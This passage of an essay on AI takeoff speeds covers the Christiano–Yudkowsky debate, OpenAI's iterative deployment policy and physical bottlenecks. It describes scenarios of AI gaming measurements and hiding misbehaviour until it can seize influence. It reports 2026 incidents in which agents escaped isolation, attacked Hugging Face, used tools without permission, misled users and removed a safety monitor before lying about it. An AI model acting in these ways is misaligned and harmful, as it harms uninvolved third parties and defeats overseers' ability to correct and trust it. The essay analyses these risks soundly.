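That is a large concession, but Christiano explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had spent money on Go before a big laboratory did, and that neglected fields are easier to improve. He expected AI research to be crowded and expensive by the time it mattered. He thought a jump as abrupt as the atomic bomb was the most that seemed plausible, and pointed out that even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky preferred the comparison with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when nothing before it had. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better before it was important. If a world-changing AI resembles the first aeroplane, people will have years to get used to it, unless it can improve itself.

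### The Olympiad bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming past events as victories without having predicted them, and asked him to bet on something, but they had trouble finding a suitable bet. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, but Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by stagnation or by a leap. Christiano also predicted that Nvidia would lose the large markup on its AI chips. Nvidia became far more profitable instead, but Yudkowsky had offered no forecast of his own, so the result doesn't count in his favour.

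They finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano stated the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which covers the contests from 2022 to 2025.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins a gold medal | 8% | 16% or more | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |

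In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind reported its own gold-medal score within days.

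The wording caused some difficulty because Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the contest. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

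Yudkowsky won the bet by a small margin. Both men had thought an AI gold medal unlikely, with Yudkowsky's forecast at 16% and Christiano's at 8%. Christiano proposed to score the bet in bits, which measure how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. The result earned Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

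Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from perhaps 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for a medal, these figures imply that he gave a medal about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't, so a medal was unlikely either way. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was no trend to extend and little investment.

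The failures on the hardest problem are no clearer as evidence. The 2025 systems solved five problems and missed the sixth. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, which defeated nearly all the human contestants, but failed on problem 3, which happened to count as the hardest under Christiano's rule. AI had therefore been close to gold for a year before reaching it.

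By his own rule, Christiano should now think a hard takeoff about as likely as not, unless other evidence has moved him back. He is a gradualist only in a relative sense. His writing from when he thought a gradual takeoff twice as likely as a sudden one is the better guide to whether his fear depends on speed.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Some researchers still defend a position close to Yudkowsky's original one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects one small group to go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence so quickly that nobody else is prepared. He doesn't think the AI would need to improve itself for this.

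Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that large language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. He adds that the design has to fit in a small genome and, like Yudkowsky and Leahy, that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. He guesses that if people work out the algorithm, a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI.

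He therefore expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on language models, puts the figure at millions of person-years. Thirty person-years is three years of work for ten researchers, or about five weeks for 300, so even by his estimate the takeoff might not be instantaneous.

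Christiano would ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that technologies that could be hugely profitable rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years before. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares finding the algorithm to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, since a proof might be elegant and still take a very long time to find.

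The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but researchers may not get all of it at once. If they half understood the cortex, they might build products that are half as good, which would give the world a warning. Byrnes's forecast also depends on his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he asserts in the essay without defending.

Two of his remarks bear on the claim about the two camps. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he feels like an outsider among them. This is only his impression, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate his isolation. He also has little hope for the regulations that accelerationists most dislike. He wants AGI to come later, but monitoring large data centres would help only a little if tens of thousands of people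 could train a superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Limits on computing power make more sense for people who disagree with him about how much hardware is needed.

### Failure without a jump

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky traced much of the danger to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Christiano answered that the danger was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He said fast takeoffs made it more useful to prepare in advance but weren't the basic reason for fear. Someone trying to kill everyone with an engineered virus, he argued, would have to work hard and could fail in many ways, whereas AIs would be new competitors with different goals, and could take the future from people unless people made a deliberate effort to prevent it.

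Christiano had described how this might happen in his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought the familiar picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly seizes power, was probably wrong, and he gave two alternatives.

In the first scenario, people train AI on what they can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade customers than to inform them, and to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Weak systems do little harm this way, because people notice when the measurement and the goal diverge and correct the problem. As the systems improve, they get better at scoring well without achieving the goal, including by manipulating the people who check the measurements. Profits and satisfaction scores rise while human judgment gradually loses influence over where society is going, and there is no single moment when people lose control.

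In the second alternative, some AI systems learn to seek influence because it helped them score well in training. They behave well while people can still shut them down, and people come to depend on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts society under strain, many systems fail or defect together, and people cannot recover. The ending is abrupt, but the progress leading to it is gradual. Misbehaviour in weaker systems would give some warning, but Christiano feared that developers would train away the visible cases and leave the systems that were better at hiding.

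Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He added 9% for most people dying in other ways soon after the arrival of powerful AI, such as in a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, which makes 46% in all. He cautioned that the numbers were rough and changed from day to day. They are much lower than Yudkowsky's. Expecting a gradual takeoff may have made Christiano less pessimistic, but most of the difference could come from their views on how hard alignment is.

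The researcher Carl Shulman shares Christiano's doubts about a sudden algorithmic leap, calling it a "separate, additional miracle" on top of the acceleration he already expects. Despite this agreement, Shulman thinks catastrophe more likely than Christiano does, Cotra said in another conversation published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

Expecting gradual progress does not determine a person's policy views either. In October 2023 Christiano supported responsible scaling policies, under which a developer promises stronger safeguards once its AI reaches stated levels of ability. Such promises suit a gradual takeoff, because someone has to detect the dangerous ability in time. But he also saw merit in a global pause, a policy that accelerationists associate with foom. He wrote that if the whole world gave priority to avoiding catastrophe, a long and well-enforced pause would reduce the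 risk much further.

### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's scenarios still involve AI systems that deceive people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the future through ordinary improvements in AI, even if no system deceives or plots against them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need artists and audiences. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, each organisation has good reason to replace people, and any that refuse will lose to competitors that do. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can do without their citizens'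 taxes and consent. These changes reinforce one another, because companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

There are good objections to this. People would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, ordinary people would also have excellent advisers to warn them about what was happening. Most people in rich countries once worked on farms and very few do now, yet ordinary people gained political power over the same period. And a process that takes decades gives voters many elections in which to stop it.

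The farming example is weaker than it looks, because displaced farm workers moved into factories and offices that needed them, which gave them bargaining power. The paper warns that workers displaced by AI may have nowhere left to move. Ownership is a better safeguard, but only for people who own something and only while the state protects their property. The objection about advisers is harder to answer. Someone whose AI really acts in their interest would not choose to lose all influence, so the theory depends on competition trapping people in an outcome that few of them want. This happens often enough with pollution and arms races, but people have sometimes escaped those traps by agreement, and good AI might make agreement easier. Permanent loss of influence seems plausible to me only as a risk, and the claim that it would lead to extinction has much less support.

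### What extra time changes

A gradual takeoff weakens the argument for fear based on surprise. But the other arguments don't depend on surprise, and a gradual takeoff could make the danger from competition worse.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whoever has the first AI in a sudden takeoff controls the whole process, so one careful team might be enough. In a gradual takeoff, many developers have similar systems and all of them have to be careful. For example, a single leader might have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while each of ten rivals has only a 5% chance because they have had more time to learn. If the rivals' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The gradual takeoff would still be safer if each failure were small enough for the rest of the world to contain, which is what Hotz and Verdon are counting on.

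More time also does little to fix misaligned incentives. If a company profits from a system that misleads its customers, it may understand the fault and keep selling the system anyway. Regulators can change the incentive, but they have to want to, and the companies will have had the same years to lobby them.

Dependence on AI grows with time. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI can discover a serious fault in the system and still be unable to switch it off, because training new radiologists takes more than a decade. A slow takeoff would give the hospital plenty of warning about the fault, but the warning would help only if the hospital had kept enough radiologists to act on it.

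## Iterative deployment: OpenAI's policy of learning from each release

A gradual takeoff helps only if somebody uses the time it provides, and OpenAI's policy for doing so is called iterative deployment. The company releases successively stronger systems, watches what goes wrong with each, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. This is the most developed version of the accelerationist reply that people can fix faults as they appear, although OpenAI, unlike Andreessen, says it treats the risk of extinction as real.

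### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI would therefore deploy less powerful versions first, to minimize situations with only "one shot to get it right". He also argued that safety research needs strong models, and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable ones.

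Hotz and Verdon treated gradual progress as a prediction, but Altman saw it partly as something developers could bring about by building AGI early. He thought that an AGI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he divided the possible futures into four, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination.

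He also said OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits, and he thought developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. He did not say what evidence would persuade him that such a moment had come. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to do everything right at some later date. The fear is that such a company would wait for a final proof of crisis that never arrives.

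### The compute overhang

Altman preferred short timelines partly because of the compute overhang, which Leahy also raised with Hotz. Leahy imagined a better algorithm exploiting the overhang, but a long halt in research could also create one, because chip makers would keep improving hardware. Suppose governments stopped AI research for ten years, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years. The first developer to resume could train a system with 32 times as much computing power for the same money, or run 32 times as many copies of it. Society would get five doublings at once instead of over a decade. Christiano warned of a similar danger if governments restricted AI for years and then suddenly lifted the restrictions.

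If research continues, developers use each hardware improvement as it arrives, so little unused capacity accumulates. AGI built early would also need an enormous and conspicuous amount of computing power, which would limit how many people could build it and how fast they could go further.

A commenter on the LessWrong post did not see how short timelines reduce the overhang. Companies could still increase their spending on training many times over, so an AGI that arrived early would have plenty of unused capacity to grow into. Another commenter replied that Altman was comparing building now with stopping for ten years and then building. Altman probably did mean that, but then his argument supports steady research over a halt and gives little support to short timelines. Ten more years of research at full speed might use up the spare capacity and leave a smaller overhang than AGI next year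 would.

Altman's conduct also drew objections. He was trying to raise money to manufacture more AI chips, and a commenter asked why anyone worried about an overhang would do that. He could answer that extra chips cause no overhang if developers use them as they arrive. But the chips that train a model can run it afterwards, so a larger supply would still let developers run more copies of the first AGI. Altman had also argued that short timelines make coordination easier, but someone else complained that ChatGPT had shortened timelines while intensifying the race between companies, which made it harder for them to coordinate.

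The overhang argument is much weaker against a short pause. At one doubling every two years, hardware improves by about 19% in six months and by little more than 1% in two weeks. Researchers might also find better algorithms during the pause, but the resulting jump would still be small compared with the jump after a ten-year ban. A government that wanted a long ban could reduce the overhang by restricting chips too, as Yudkowsky proposes, or by lifting the limits in stages.

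### From one leap to many steps

OpenAI restated its policy in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, it argued, all developers can do is practise for that moment, by treating current systems with far more caution than their power seems to require. If progress is continuous, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

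OpenAI has said more plainly than almost anyone else in the dispute what it would do if the other side's forecast were right. According to OpenAI, people who expected discontinuous progress thought releasing ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected continuous progress thought it was a chance to learn. If that were the whole explanation, changing either side's forecast would change its view of the release. But Christiano expected continuous progress and was still afraid, so other beliefs must matter too.

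OpenAI cited its 2019 language model GPT-2 as an example of its earlier thinking, because it had initially withheld the model for fear of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from smallest to largest, which looks like an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage also thought the new statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

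OpenAI has since changed the wording. An earlier version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the company's past caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The current version presents that caution as the way developers would learn about safety in a discontinuous world. The revision makes the old policy sound less like a mistake, but OpenAI still concludes in favour of deployment.

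MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objected that the company had not explained what it meant by "continuous" and that its plan relied on unproven assumptions. The definition matters because OpenAI's policy requires enough time between systems to learn from each one, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee that time.

At the end of January 2025, Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. About five weeks later, OpenAI published its view that AI progress is continuous, without mentioning Altman's shift. The two positions are compatible if progress is continuous but fast, though learning from each release becomes difficult in that case. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, but that he expected people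 to experience it gradually.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who don't worry much about AI expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff, in which AI takes a long time to transform the physical world. Altman had called a similar combination the safest.

### Aircraft and reactors

People who favour learning from releases often point out that engineers made other dangerous machines safe by trial and error. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument on X in May 2024. He was responding to Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team and had just resigned, warning that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun thought this was like urgently demanding, in 1925, a safe way to carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.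 He argued that nobody could have done that before the turbojet was invented, and that jets became safe through decades of careful refinement. He paired the analogy with a forecast of slow progress, expecting AI to need years to become as clever as a cat.

The history of jet travel supports him, but it also shows what trial and error requires. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until it burst, which showed that the metal was failing from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

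This worked because the failures were obvious and the crashes left the manufacturer and the investigators able to study them. The investigators also found the true cause, though only after the first repair had dealt with the wrong one. The airline kept the Comets on the ground until engineers had fixed the fault, so the weakness did not go into bigger and faster aircraft in the meantime.

AI may not meet any of these conditions. A system that misleads its users can hide a failure, and a powerful enough one might leave nobody able to investigate. Researchers can't yet inspect a neural network as thoroughly as engineers can inspect cracked metal. If a company stops to find a fault, its competitors may also keep going.

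OpenAI makes a different comparison with aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars, which use several layers of protection so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If four layers each miss one fault in ten and fail independently, only one fault in 10,000 gets through. If the same faults tend to defeat every layer, the figure could be closer to one in ten. A persistent AI agent, unlike metal fatigue, might search for a way around the next safeguard.

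The company has acknowledged part of this problem. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any of their most advanced training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI doubted that it could make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a difficulty for the continuous view of 2025, because if each level brings new kinds of behaviour, developers learn less about the next system from the current one.

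### When a fix takes six months

Whether developers can fix a fault before the next step depends on how fast the steps come. If they need six months to find, understand and correct a fault, they can do so only if the steps are at least six months apart.

| Time for capability to double | Growth during the six months | Time allowed for a fix if growth is to stay at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
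| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

If capability doubles every 12 months, developers apply the correction to a system not much stronger than the one in which they found the fault. If it doubles every month, they would be applying the correction to a system 64 times as capable, with little reason to think it would still work.

Developers could address this problem in two ways. They might use AI to find and repair faults more quickly, so that the six months shrink as capability grows. This would help with ordinary programming errors, but less with faults that appear only after many people have used a system for a long time. A developer can also stop training until the repair is ready, so that its own systems don't advance faster than its understanding of them. Its competitors' systems would still improve at the rate shown in the table, so the developer has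 to decide how long it can wait.

### A failure that allows no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, object to trial and error even when there is plenty of time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes their full case that methods have to work the first time on the first AI able to overpower its makers, an argument one of Leahy's defenders summed up as "no do-overs." They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but cannot bring back to repair.

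Practice still helps even if the objection is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's methods start with a 50% chance of failing on the critical system, and each earlier release reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. The chance falls to about 30% after five releases and about 6% after twenty. The developer gets only one attempt either way, but that attempt is much more likely to succeed in a gradual takeoff with more releases.

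Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that lessons carry over. An AI that could not escape could not show what it would do if it were able to, so good behaviour in weaker systems might be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. If the critical system is so different that what developers have learned no longer applies, the chance of failure returns to 50% even after twenty releases. OpenAI partly accepts this point. In its 2025 statement, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones and said it did not want to assume that alignment would happen by default.

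So OpenAI's policy works only if takeoff is slow enough to give the company repeated chances to practise and alignment is easy enough for that practice to help.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an example of the policy working. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it, in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It had seen no serious evasion in the weeks since, and it concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

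OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. In one case, the model published a technical result on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already used it in their own work. The result was harmless, a better way to train a small language model, but withdrawing something more dangerous would have been just as ineffective.

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company discovered on the same day, 20 July, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed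 to work in isolation. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI was also testing an unreleased model called Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face breach. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

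On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the breach and the Astra findings as the company's reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

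Later that month, an agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost". S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI had acknowledged unwanted contacts between its agents and US government services, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the agents had stolen no private data in the incidents it had examined.

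At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes used tools or services without permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI may still use the underlying model as a basis for further training.

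### Did the doctrine work?

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it did. OpenAI found the fault before releasing the model and gave up a planned launch because of it. That partly answers the comparison with an oil company, since OpenAI slowed down without waiting for a catastrophe. Altman presented the August measures as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

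The failures were also survivable. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size. OpenAI also responded fairly quickly, restarting the large training run about seven weeks after the attack began. In seven weeks, capability grows by a factor of about 1.1 if it doubles every 12 months, 1.3 if it doubles every four months, and three if it doubles every month. At the two slower rates, OpenAI could reasonably expect what it had learned to remain relevant.

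But the faults reached real systems before OpenAI corrected them. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Hugging Face suffered the damage without having agreed to take part in the experiment. People who say that society learns from each release are usually thinking of customers who chose to use a product.

OpenAI had also had a warning. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it had paused and corrected the long-running model after the model got past its restrictions during internal use. Yet the company did not strengthen its testing environments in time to prevent a larger failure of the same general kind. The safeguards added in August also failed to prevent the September escape, about three weeks after the large run restarted. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says that it now trains its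 most advanced models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone. This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI adopted it only after several incidents.

These incidents also happened during training, testing and internal use, before OpenAI had released the models involved. A policy of learning from releases offers little protection against systems that are dangerous during development. In September, Altman conceded that the industry's earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'*. OpenAI has since corrected its policy by extending its reviews to training, which follows the policy's own method of learning from experience.

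It is harder to tell whether each model is safer than the last. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but some measures got worse again with GPT-6.1. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran simulated tests with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In those tests, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported in September. The two sets of tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they don't clearly show steady improvement. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes an October disclosure by OpenAI that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. It was published by The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet, so its account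 deserves some caution.

These incidents don't test Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because people could still stop the system in every case. They show that OpenAI learns, sometimes slowly, from failures that are small enough to recover from.

### Less to see, and a limit on the gap

Trial and error also depends on people still being able to see the failures. OpenAI's researchers monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. If he is right, developers will find it harder to notice faults as those faults become more dangerous.

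Evidence on whether progress is continuous is mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.80 made sharp gains in hacking and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Modest drops in the score thus came with abrupt gains in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

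The measure covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, so some of the apparent jumps may come from later stages. According to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, a forecast that others can check.

By the end of November Altman had moved further from his 2023 position. He and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their reasoning, even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Iterative deployment is a way to find and fix faults, so it offers no protection against a system that has no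 faults but is too far ahead of people. Yudkowsky had told Hotz in 2023 that the size of that gap was what mattered.

Altman still wants to build smarter AI and release it in steps. He wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more", and admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about. According to Business Today, he thought it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they did the last four. His view of takeoff speed changed before the incidents of 2026, but OpenAI slowed its training only after them, so it is hard to say how much his new view contributed to the change in policy.

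## Physical limits and the argument that intelligence is not magic

OpenAI's policy works only if developers get enough time between one system and the next. Many people who doubt a sudden takeoff think developers will get that time whatever they do, because real-world processes are slow. An AI may think quickly, but cells still take days to grow, factories take years to build, and hospitals and courts change slowly. On this view, an AI could not suddenly overpower humanity, however clever it was.

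Hotz used this argument against Leahy and Yudkowsky, but several of its best-known defenders aren't accelerationists. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, thinks AI might be able to take over the world. Some accelerationists write as if the limits hardly existed. Andreessen, for example, calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" (quoted in Farrell and Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, 2026).

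The argument combines three claims, and each has different consequences.

| Claim | What it would mean for takeoff speed | What it would mean for danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't become much more intelligent than people | There would be no takeoff far beyond human level | People would have little reason to fear a superior mind |
| AI can't change the physical world quickly | Output and physical technology would grow gradually, though AI's own abilities might not | People would have more time to respond, if they noticed the danger |
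| AI can't do great harm through computers and people alone | Almost nothing | AI would need robots or weapons of its own first |

### Chollet on bottlenecks outside the brain

François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, quoting it at length.

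Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a conveyor belt, which does not increase the factory line's output. He observed that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power. He also thought that self-improving systems already surround us, since better robots build better robots and rich investors get richer, but that none grows explosively because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. He believed that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

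Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the modest power of geniuses is little evidence of what a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's could do. He accepted that an AI needs some experience of the world, but not that it needs a lot. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play Go better than any human.

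In those three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program could practise so quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas no computer can simulate a patient well enough to replace a clinical trial.

Chollet also claimed that recursively self-improving systems progress linearly in practice. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim. But this growth is hardly explosive, and Chollet could still make the weaker claim that bottlenecks stop the growth rate from rising much.

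The two sides disagreed less about bottlenecks than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that their progress might be only 50 times faster. So he accepted that bottlenecks exist but thought they would still allow an enormous acceleration.

### Pilots without planes

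In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tried to estimate how severe the bottlenecks are. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a project that is waiting for an experiment may gain little from more intelligence. He then asked what would slow down "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

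His list has five items:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by only ten days.
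- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI with good values would not simply override them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation takes energy.

Amodei expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and also the idea that it would add very little. He was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects can run in parallel, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

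A simple formula shows what such estimates assume. Suppose a fraction w of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s. The project then runs 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast as before.

| Share of time that nobody can shorten | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
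| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 48 times | 50 times |

If all the projects run one after another, Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speedup in biology corresponds to about 10% unavoidable waiting, and Yudkowsky's estimate of a fiftyfold speedup in AI research corresponds to about 2%. The two estimates are compatible because they concern different fields. Someone who expects laboratory work to limit the pace of biology can still expect AI research to speed up far more, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents it.

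The share of waiting that is unavoidable can also fall. Amodei noted that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. No physical limit required that delay. He expected that intelligence would provide ways around many of the other limits over time, such as replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

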